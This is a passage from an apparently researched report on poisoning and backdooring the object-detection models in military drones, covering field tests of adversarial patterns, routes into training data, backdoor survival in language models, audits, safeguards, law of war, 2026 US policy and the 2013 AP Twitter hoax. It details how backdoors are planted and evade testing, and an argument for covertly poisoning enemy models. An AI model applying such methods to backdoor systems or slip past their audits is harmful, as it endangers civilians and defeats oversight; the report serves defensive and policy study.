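| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

With only ten flights per drone, these rates are rough. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Still, the experiment shows that a printed object can steer a commercial drone outdoors, which many digital studies only assume. PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether a tracked box behaves like a pedestrian, did not reliably detect the attacks. It flagged 60.7 percent of those using the basic pattern, but only 2.8 percent when Xie and colleagues had designed the pattern to look consistent over time.

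The umbrella is an adversarial example. The drones were unarmed, and the pattern changed how closely they followed someone, not whom they followed. The study is still relevant to armed drones that lock on to a target for the last stretch of their flight, because they also depend on a model that tracks something through a camera. Nobody has published a comparable test on such a drone.

### Reaching the training data

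A poisoner first has to get altered examples into the data the weapon's model learns from. Hershkovitz argues that this is easier than breaking into a classified network, because corrupting a widely reused public data set or model can be enough. He calls this a "one-to-many" compromise, in which a single poisoned resource ends up in thousands of systems. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) similarly write that no single organisation can practically vet all the public data and ready-made models AI development relies on. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

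Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that workers who collect, label or score data for commercial AI companies could plant a backdoor deliberately, or an enemy could use them to plant one. Weapons makers normally have to document every component and its origin, a requirement called traceability. Commercial AI models don't come with such records, so a military buyer can't rule out tampering. The paper also mentions a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield. If a targeting model were trained on such pictures, a fault in the image generator could carry over to it.

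Civilian and military computer vision overlap. Garcia and Katirai examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44 percent of them. About 30 percent of those did not disclose the ties publicly. But a company with military customers doesn't necessarily train its weapons software on public pictures. There is no public example of a weapon in service whose detector learned from data that an outsider could alter, and such an example would make the case for easy access much stronger. Hershkovitz writes that defence agencies frequently adapt public models, but he is describing tools for intelligence analysts.

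*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps major's thesis on fighting autonomous weapons, considers a more specific route. It refers to a French proposal to train a vehicle-recognition system on openly available pictures of military vehicles. An attacker could alter such pictures, leave their labels correct and wait for the developers to collect them. Strom assumed that the attacker knew both the training set and the algorithm. In his simulations, an attacker who knew only what the data looked like in general was at a considerable disadvantage to one who had the actual data, which suggests that this assumption matters.

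An attacker with access to the developer's computers may not need to poison the data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems* (2025) notes that, with such access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. The attacker could, for example, change the finished model's parameters directly, which Reese and colleagues list as a separate way to plant a backdoor.

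### Surviving retraining and testing

Poisoned data that reaches a public data set or model still has to affect the final product. Further training can weaken a backdoor, as it did with the ones Chan and colleagues planted to make their detectors misclassify objects.

Backdoors in language models seem to be more durable. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which researchers poisoned only 0.1 percent of a model's initial training data, and three of four kinds of attack still had measurable effects after all later training. In another study, safety training failed to remove a backdoor and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. It isn't clear how much of this applies to the small detectors that fit on a drone. Reese and colleagues found that methods for detecting backdoors often fail when applied to a different type of AI, and the backdoors' durability may not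 carry over either.

*Attacking and Deceiving Military AI Systems* (2023), from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, covers experiments with three ways to sabotage machine-learning systems. One was to corrupt the data used to train an image classifier to recognise objects such as tanks. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, the attack worked for a saboteur with approximate advance knowledge. This directly supports the first half of the scenario, in which poisoned data lead to a wrong label. However, a classifier that labels whole pictures is easier to attack than a detector, and the experiment did not test whether a wrong label would lead to a strike.

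Ordinary test images don't reveal a backdoor, so TrojAI examined whether specialists can find one by inspecting the model itself. Its organisers built large sets of clean and backdoored models, including object detectors, and challenged research teams to tell them apart. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the parameters, which was fast and worked best on small models, but the signs of tampering were weaker in large ones. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach. Teams also tried to remove backdoors and could reduce the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

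A well-equipped buyer therefore has a real chance of finding a backdoor, especially in a compact model, but can't prove that none exists. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks of this type. It also says that the Air Force's testing cannot cover every potential cyber problem.

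### Meeting the right scene

The trigger has to appear in view of the drone's camera, large enough to be detected and close to the people the attacker wants to harm. Few civilians would knowingly display it, so the attacker must mark their vehicles or surroundings, or pick a trigger that is already there. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to naturally occurring features of a scene, according to Reese and colleagues. But a feature that appears near many civilians is also more likely to appear in the buyer's test images and expose the backdoor.

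In a 2022 study by the US think tank RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how well patterns designed to disrupt object detection work when filmed from the air. They drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, then ran the video through three detection models whose details they knew. Digital versions of the patterns reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed versions on the Jeep disrupted detection at low altitude, but stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

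An attacker needs a much larger pattern when the aircraft flies higher. An aircraft at 25,000 feet is 250 times as far away as one at 100 feet, so a three-foot panel would have to be 750 feet wide to look the same through the same camera. A longer lens would allow a smaller pattern, but Zhang and colleagues still thought that patterns might need to be at least as large as football fields, too large to put on a moving vehicle.

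The umbrellas made by Xie and colleagues worked well within 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. Two experiments with different cameras and aims have thus found similar range limits. The short range strongly protects a surveillance aircraft several kilometres up, but it gives much less protection to a small armed drone, which ends its flight within a few metres of its target.

RAND's results come from adversarial examples on normally trained models. A poisoning trigger could be easier to recognise at a distance, because the attacker can train the model to detect it. Zhang and colleagues also studied only how to hide an object, and left false targets, which are the danger to civilians, for future work.

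That choice affects one of their best arguments, which is that hiding has to work almost continuously. At 30 images per second, even if a pattern fooled the model in 99 percent of images, the model would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to follow it. But if an attacker wants a civilian car labelled as military, a trigger that worked in only one image in a hundred would produce a false military label about every 3.3 seconds. Whether this could lead to a strike depends on how many matching labels the targeting software requires in a row, and armies don't publish that setting.

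Other sensors make an attack harder. A pattern made for a camera would probably not affect radar, so a drone or command centre that compares the two could detect a conflict. Radar has weaknesses too. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to vehicles in radar images, the model's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining it on images with reflectors brought average precision back up to 56 percent, so this kind of attack may work only until the defender notices it.

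### Passing the human check

If a person has to approve the strike, that person must also believe the false label. The Kabul strike suggests that this may not be very difficult to achieve. The operators there watched eight hours of accurate video with no misleading label, and they still saw a bomber because they expected one. A label that read "military truck" would have strengthened that expectation. An absurd label, such as a tank in a school corridor, would be far more likely to make someone look again, so a poisoner would do best to cause errors that people also make.

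In RAND's imagined conflict, analysts have time to check only what the AI flags, so an enemy who produces many false alarms can overwhelm them or force them to ignore the system. For a country at war, that may be a better use of poisoned data than causing a single atrocity. Hershkovitz similarly argues that mere suspicion of poisoning could lead commanders to slow down, overrule their systems or abandon them.

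On drones that guide themselves over the last stretch, the pilot approves the target before the software takes over. The pilot may approve the correct vehicle, then lose the link and be unable to intervene if the tracker jumps to another one. Rules on human approval, which the next section examines, offer little protection against errors that occur afterward.

### Easier ways to fool the same drone

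An attacker could also use adversarial examples instead of poisoning. Strom compared the two on simulated data, using linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates two clusters of points with a straight line. An attacker can make it misclassify a chosen point by moving that point across the line, which is an adversarial example, or by poisoning the data, moving one training point so far that the line shifts past the chosen point. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoned training point had to move, on average, 164.9 times as far as the chosen point in the adversarial example. The poisoned classifiers kept only 77.5 percent of their former accuracy, which a buyer would probably notice.

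Much of the ratio probably comes from the rule that the attacker could alter only one training point. If one point in a cluster of n moves by a distance D, the cluster's average moves by only D/n, so a single point has to move very far to shift the line. An attacker who can alter hundreds of pictures would need to change each one less. Strom's attack also had no trigger. It shifted the whole line and so reduced accuracy everywhere, whereas a backdoor is designed to preserve accuracy when the trigger is absent. Strom concluded that both types of attack are viable and urged the US military to study how to use them.

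Another advantage of adversarial examples is that they require little inside information. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that labelled 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, then attacked it using different amounts of inside information.

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
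| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

A complete outsider did nearly as much damage as someone with a copy of the model. These were digital attacks on small images of everyday objects, and the Jeep experiment shows how much can go wrong outdoors. But an attacker who uses an adversarial example doesn't need to reach the training data or worry about retraining years in advance.

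The TrojAI teams found that models often learn bad shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them much like planted backdoors. An enemy who captured a drone could search its model for such a shortcut without having poisoned anything. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attack methods involving no machine learning at all are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

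### How hard is it, then?

The sceptics have the better experiments, but few of those experiments test this threat. RAND's field trial used realistic distances and camera angles, but it tested adversarial examples that hide objects rather than poisoning. Strom tested poisoning, but on two-dimensional points, with no pictures, drones or triggers. FOI's experiment is closer to the subject than either, and its results favour the attacker.

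What the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues says about finding and removing backdoors is based on years of trials. The organisers had backdoored the models in those trials themselves, so the trials can't show how easily an outsider could backdoor a weapon. On that question, the report relies on published research and on reasoning about how developers share data. The AI Now paper and the INSS primer rely throughout on reasoning from other people's studies, and the primer is not always careful with them. In the primer, Hershkovitz illustrates how a trigger can activate "latent poisoning" with a famous experiment in which a sticker made models misread a stop sign. Those models had been trained normally, so the sticker was an adversarial example, not a trigger for poisoning.

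The warnings also tend to describe attacks that would harm someone other than civilians. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), a news article about the TrojAI report, repeats one of the programme's examples, in which a particular insignia makes an AI system classify a soldier as a civilian. An attacking army would want this error because it would protect its troops. The reverse error, which puts civilians in danger, would mainly appeal to someone who wants to provoke outrage against the drone's owner.

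Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of corrupting the training data of one particular weapon. If that works, the backdoor has a 50 percent chance of surviving retraining and testing. The trigger then has a 20 percent chance of appearing properly in the right scene, and the false label has a 50 percent chance of getting past any human check. The chance of overall success is

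0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

or 1 percent. Now suppose that the attacker poisons a public data set from which 50 different weapons learn. The chance of corrupting it is still 20 percent, but after that each weapon has its own 5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) of failing. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one weapon attacks the wrong people is

0.2 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 0.18

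or about 18 percent. RAND's doubts apply best to the first calculation and the INSS warning to the second. But the second attacker gives up almost all control over the result. The weapon that fails could belong to any army that used the data, including the attacker's own, and the trigger would still have to be in front of it on the day.

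## What protects civilians from a drone with a poisoned model?

Developers and armed forces can protect civilians from a poisoned model by checking the data before training, inspecting the finished model, limiting where the drone may attack and having a person approve each strike. Armed forces adopted most of these safeguards for accidents and ordinary faults. A backdoor planted through poisoned data is harder to stop because its author designed it to stay hidden during testing.

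### Checking the data

Provenance, a checkable record of where a piece of data came from and who has altered it, often relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel or label gives a different code. A developer who recalculates the hashes just before training will notice if someone has broken into the server and relabelled civilian trucks as military ones. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since its owner recorded the hash, so it won't reveal whether an attacker altered the photograph before then.

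False labels can also come from the people hired to label the data. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of deceiving military AI, Kwik (2024) notes that some developers use open data without verifying the source, or leave the labelling to non-experts and outside firms. The Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones.

To catch false labels, a developer can have several people label each image independently and send any disagreement to a trusted reviewer. Suppose an attacker controls 5 percent of the labellers, and the developer assigns k of them to each image at random. A false label goes unchallenged only if all k work for the attacker, which has a probability of about 0.05ᵏ. In a set of 100,000 images, the attacker could falsify about 5,000 labels if each image has one labeller, 250 if it has two and 13 if it has three. Extra labellers don't help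 against clean-label attacks, in which every label is correct.

Screening the images can catch some poisoned ones. AutoDetect, the TNO method, found most images with visible triggers but did little better than guessing for some of those triggers. Screening for odd patterns also fails when the trigger is an ordinary object that belongs in the scene.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should poison enemy models, so he considers these defences from the attacker's side. He expects validated data sets and anomaly detection to make sustained poisoning difficult. He thinks a compromised enemy engineer would have the best chance of success, but at the highest risk. Provenance checks are weakest against such an engineer, who can approve false data with a genuine signature.

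Congress has begun to add security rules for military AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 includes physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems and a framework for assessing models. Secure servers protect data from intruders, but they can't correct data that was already false when it was loaded onto them.

### Auditing the finished model

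Auditors check the model itself for signs of a backdoor, as the research teams in IARPA's TrojAI programme did. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that an audit catches 90 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of clean models. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and 10 of those pass along with 8,910 clean ones. The chance that a model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 100 before the audit to about 1 in 900 after it passes. This assumes that the attacker didn't prepare for the audit. A backdoor built to evade the audit's method could pass far more often.

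In adversarial testing, a "red team" attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to build such a team for AI-enabled military systems through its SABER programme. A red team is well placed to find adversarial examples and the accidental shortcuts that TrojAI researchers call natural Trojans, because it can keep altering the scene until the model fails. But it will find a planted backdoor only if one of its attempts comes close enough to the trigger.

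An audit applies only to the model version the auditors examined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires new testing when a system's operation changes, for example through machine learning. This is sensible because every update can bring in new data. But if the testers reuse their trigger-free images, they will miss new backdoors as well as old ones.

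### A second sensor and a smaller area

Once the drone is in use, a second sensor can help catch false labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trigger makes the camera model label 90 percent of civilian trucks as military, while a separate thermal model mislabels 5 percent. If the drone attacks only when both models label a truck as military, and their errors are independent, the rate falls to 4.5 percent. However, the drone also misses more real targets. If each model recognises 90 percent of military trucks, both recognise only 81 percent, and a commander who is losing trucks to the enemy may want to drop the requirement.

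The camera and thermal models may not make errors independently, because developers can save work by labelling a scene once and using that label for both pictures. An attacker who falsifies the label poisons both models. Two sensors protect civilians most when different people have collected and labelled the training data for each.

Intelligence records can serve as a second source too, if they are up to date. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 schoolgirls. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites press reports of internal US investigations suggesting that the school was mistaken for a military base because of outdated data. According to the internal report, the cause was human error, not the technology. Nobody has suggested that an enemy corrupted the records, but a planted false entry could have had the same result.

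Limits on where and when a drone may attack don't depend on its object detector. If a drone can attack only along a stretch of front line without civilian traffic, it won't strike a bus in a town 20 kilometres away, whatever label the model gives the bus. However, false navigation signals can defeat the area limit, and many battles take place in towns where people still live.

Limits on target type are weaker because the software applies them to the detector's label, so a bus labelled as a military truck can become a permitted target. A narrower list of permitted targets helps mainly when someone checks the label against the picture, because a bus looks much less like a tank than like an army truck. Directive 3000.09 also requires a system that cannot stay within its limits to end the engagement or ask its operator for input. A poisoned detector might not trigger that rule, because the rest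 of the software would process a confident wrong label the same way as a correct one.

### Does human approval help?

US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding before launch where and when to use the weapon. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

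Even when a person must approve each strike, time pressure can reduce the check to a formality. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was male. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts must verify targets independently. If the report is right, such a check would have caught very few false labels.

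More time alone doesn't solve the problem. The team behind the Kabul strike had watched the car for hours but, like the Patriot operator who authorised the shot at the British Tornado, lacked a reliable independent source that contradicted their first impression.

Trust in machine advice also varies with how much people know about AI. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a person. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public making decisions without real consequences, so the results may not transfer to trained drone crews. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could lead operators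 to trust it more than they should.

A backdoor exploits the trust that operators develop in a reliable model. If a detector is right 99 times out of 100, an operator who always accepts its label will be right just as often, and one who overrules it on a hunch will usually be wrong. Months of normal use therefore teach operators to accept the label. One way to counter this is to have the operator classify the vehicle before seeing the machine's label, which gives the army two independent classifications. This takes longer, and it works only if the picture is clear enough for a person to identify the vehicle.

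### The proposal to test for protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that international law protects, such as medics and ambulances. The 2026 Just Security article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that the Pentagon test whether its targeting systems recognise these emblems. A system would fail the test if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that someone had validated the system for local conditions, including the aid organisations working in the area.

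The article argues that the Pentagon has no specific requirement of this kind, and that its targeting models learn mostly from pictures of combat and lawful targets. Emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data, or the models treat them as background, but this is an inference because the data are secret. Aid convoys can also resemble military ones, because both may use armoured vehicles, guarded compounds and a lot of radio equipment.

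The proposed test is easy to define and would catch a model that had never learned what a red cross means. If a system passed 300 independent trials without an error, the rule of three would put its failure rate in similar scenes below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The test would also expose a backdoor that used the emblem as its trigger, because the testers would be showing the model that trigger. A model with a backdoor that used any other trigger could pass every trial and still make the drone attack an ambulance once the trigger was in view.

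Most civilians don't display an emblem, so even a perfect score on emblem recognition would offer little protection to a family in a car. The article acknowledges that emblem recognition won't end civilian harm and that hostile actors may misuse emblems or "poison training data to provoke public condemnation", but argues that an enemy's crimes don't release an army from its duty to protect civilians.

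Fighters could abuse a rule against striking vehicles marked with a red cross by painting the cross on a missile launcher, though the law already forbids this. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that sensors could detect at several frequencies, because people who launch a weapon from far away may never see the target. It also considers how to distribute the emblem in ways that limit misuse. Just Security supports such research but objects that the existing proposals face high technical hurdles, and prefers to start with the emblems already in use.

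### What the law requires

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires precautions. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective before attacking. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law binds it to similar duties.

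What counts as "feasible" is open to argument when a label is false and nobody can see why. Kwik argues that a drone's user must monitor the system, intervene if it unexpectedly endangers civilians and make it resilient to deception. But this responsibility covers only the kinds of tampering the user could foresee and identify. An army that ignored repeated wrong labels on civilian cars would be at fault, but one that followed every reasonable procedure and still missed a sophisticated backdoor might not be.

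Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Kwik applies the same distinction here, so officials who recklessly approve a model built from unsafe data are more likely to have violated their duties than officials deceived by a very capable enemy. Provenance records therefore also give lawyers evidence of whether the developers took care. A review can't find a backdoor that the engineers' tests missed.

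### US policy in 2026

On top of the ordinary weapons review, Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as approving at both stages. The under secretary for research joins them at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for "urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason.

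These rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements and required the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 90 days, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), so the update was due in early September. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so it isn't clear which safeguards will remain.

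US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to his office, he also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would withdraw permission for US bases and flights. This comes close to the poisoning scenario, because an adversary with this aim would gain more from civilian deaths than from a drone that missed its target.

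The Pentagon has also pressed suppliers to drop their own restrictions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The department then took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

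The organisation that will use such weapons is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. More drones with the same model would mean more copies of any backdoor, and fielding them faster would leave less time to look for one.

### The decision in Geneva

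International rules specific to autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed going straight to negotiations on a rulebook.

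The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from the perspective of treaty campaigners. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the agreement a significant achievement.

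A future agreement could require states to secure the data and models in their weapons, building on principles from 2019 that already ask them to consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. It could also limit where autonomous weapons operate and what they may attack, which would reduce the harm from a faulty model whether or not anyone had poisoned it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) published a working paper in August on what a binding agreement should contain. Until states reach an agreement, the general law of war applies.

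### May an army poison its enemy's models?

Conti's case for poisoning a foreign army's models rests mainly on US law. Title 50 of the US Code allows covert action, meaning activities to influence conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the government's role. The president must approve the operation in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition and could begin in peacetime, long before the models reach a battlefield. The goal he typically describes is to make an enemy drone misidentify US equipment.

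He accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't formally bind such operations in peacetime, but he wants planners to follow its principles anyway. He says they should poison only models with military purposes and design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. He adds that if a corrupted system harms civilians, the enemy may blame the United States. He treats this largely as a risk to the country's reputation and proposes managing it through careful targeting, oversight and information campaigns.

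This plan's weak point is that the attacker must control how the poisoned model behaves. In the TNO experiment, the poisoned detectors labelled many vehicles as military trucks even when the trigger was absent. A more skilful attacker might do better, but one who poisons a secret foreign model can't test the finished model and may not learn how later training changed it. Poisoning a public data set would be easier, but it would also affect civilian users and other armies, which Conti's own principle of distinction rules out.

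Kwik asks when a person behind a deception legally becomes an attacker, with all the duties towards civilians that this involves. Many lawyers now count an act as an attack if it foreseeably leads to death, injury or destruction, so altering a data set could qualify even though it isn't violent in itself. Kwik applies this test to five aims the deceiver might have.

| The author's aim | Example | Is the author the attacker? |
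|---|---|---|
| Make the weapon hit its own side | A drone strikes its owner's convoy | Yes |
| Make the weapon hit civilians | A drone strikes a market | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Make the weapon fire at false targets of any kind | A drone detects tanks that don't exist | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make the weapon overlook targets | A drone ignores the author's trucks | Usually not |
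| Make the weapon less reliable in general | A drone makes more errors of every kind | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, on the third row. Under the manual, a hacker who intends a weapon to strike indiscriminately takes on the attacker's responsibility, but one who merely foresees this does not. Kwik thinks foresight should be enough. The drone's user often can't detect the deception in time, so if the hacker has no duty to protect civilians either, nobody will take the necessary precautions.

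Poisoning without a trigger is less likely to qualify as an attack, because the harm may come much later and depend on the user's choices. Kwik gives the example of an adversary who makes a system more likely to fire, but the user won't deploy it until the following month. The adversary can't calculate the danger to civilians in an operation that nobody has planned yet. A backdoor is more likely to qualify, because the adversary who plants it largely controls when and where the error occurs. Following Conti's advice to use narrowly defined triggers would make civilian deaths less likely, but under Kwik's test it would also make the United States more clearly responsible for any violence the triggers caused.

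Much of what Conti proposes would fall in the fourth row, because a drone that overlooks US vehicles is less violent than before. Versions that make the model label soldiers as civilians are more doubtful, because the deception resembles perfidy, the crime of abusing an enemy's respect for protected people. Kwik leans towards the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, but he thinks the charge is stronger if an operator cancels a strike because of the false label.

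Applying any of this after a strike would require evidence about what whoever poisoned the model knew and wanted. Kwik suggests inferring this from the design of the deception, since a backdoor that works only in a narrow situation is unlikely to be an accident. But the drone's user is probably the only party with the records needed for that analysis, and it may have its own reasons to blame an enemy for the deaths.

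## Have false reports already set off automated selling?

A false report almost certainly set off automated selling on 23 April 2013, when a hoax about the White House pushed US shares down by about 1 percent for a few minutes. Nobody has established whether trading programs reacted to the hoax itself or to selling by people who had read it. False reports also moved prices in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but there is little public evidence of how much of that trading was automated.

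### Ten minutes in April 2013

Jamais Cascio, a fellow at the US think tank Institute for the Future, had predicted something similar almost a year earlier. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) recounts his blog post, which said that hackers would plant a fake story on a major news site, Twitter bots would repost it and the market would crash.

Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), probably with a password from phishing emails that staff had received a few hours before, according to The Conversation. At 1:07:50 p.m. in New York on 23 April, they posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was at about 1,578 at 1:07 p.m., just before the post.

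*Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013) reported that the S&P 500 had dropped to 1,563.03 by 1:10. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, the trader Jonathan Corpina phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and said nothing was going on. AP announced that hackers had taken its account, the White House confirmed that Obama was fine, and the S&P 500 regained its losses within three minutes. The Dow Jones index, which had lost 143 points, took until 1:18 to recover fully, according to AP's own report, *Twitter hoax highlights danger of algorithmic trading* (Condon).

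The S&P 500's fall works out at about 0.9 percent, or $136 billion. That is the drop in the combined market value of its companies, calculated from the latest prices, and most of their shareholders sold nothing. Condon's statement that investors unloaded $134 billion worth of stock confuses this loss in value with sales. Trading was still heavy. More than 620,000 E-mini contracts, the most popular futures on the S&P 500, changed hands between 1:09 and 1:12, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). Each was worth $50 times the index, so the total was close to $49 billion.

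A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, but nobody had corroborated this when Condon wrote. It is unclear whether the hackers meant to move the market. The Conversation's article calls the fall a likely side effect that they had not foreseen.

### Did programs or people sell first?

If trading programs sold because of the post itself, a hoaxer only needs to get false text into a feed they trade on. If people sold first, the hoaxer has to fool people, and the programs only make prices fall faster and further.

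Several traders were sure that programs had read the post. One of them told Wang and colleagues that "no human believed the story," which was an exaggeration. A futures broker in Chicago described phones lighting up and shouting from other desks as customers who had seen AP's report called for confirmation.

*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013), a Wall Street Journal article published two weeks later, went further and presented as fact that a program searching for keywords had started the selling. The article relies on the judgement of programmers and traders, and regulators had not identified a firm running such a program. It has better evidence that some programs read Twitter, because they avoided the crash by doing so. These programs looked for confirmation from other verified sources and in the market, found none, and automatically stopped trading.

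Few firms seem to have let a program trade directly on tweets. Businessweek's *How Many HFT Firms Actually Use Twitter to Trade?* (2013) reported that the data company RavenPack scored news items from 0 (bad) to 100 (good) and sold the scores to 12 of the 20 best-performing quantitative hedge funds. Most clients used a score as one input among many. RavenPack's chief executive had heard of a "handful" of high-frequency firms that fed raw tweets into their algorithms, but could not name one. Another company, Gnip, was sending the raw Twitter feed to more than a dozen large quantitative funds, but it is not known how they used it.

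The best argument that people sold first is the timing. Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex analysed market data, told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the post. Most trading algorithms respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader concluded that people made the first trades and programs then joined the selling.

The delay does not settle the question, because a program that waits to see whether a post spreads, or that gets its news through an intermediary, could also take several seconds. In April 2015 a data firm tweeted Twitter's earnings before their official release, and Twitter's shares plunged six seconds later. *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms* (Karppi, 2015) reports that analysts attributed the fall to high-frequency traders. The tweet was true, but the case shows that an automated reaction can take seconds.

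Richard Brown, who ran Thomson Reuters' machine-readable news business, made statements that support both sides of the dispute. He told The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* that the fall was probably a human response, which electronic trading then accelerated. But he also told Condon that the post combined words that even the slowest computer couldn't miss. His company sold news feeds, which did not include Twitter, to trading programs, so he had a commercial interest in the question.

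Programs could also deepen the fall by cancelling offers to buy. High-frequency firms earn much of their income by constantly offering to buy and sell, and many cancelled their offers when they noticed unusual activity. Hunsader said that 20 percent of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at each cent below the current price. A sale of 5,000 shares then lowers the price by 5 cents. If buyers cancel nine-tenths of those orders, only 100 shares can be sold at each price, and the same sale lowers it by 50 cents. People withdrew too, including a gold trader who told Reuters he had pulled all his orders because he wanted to know what was going on.

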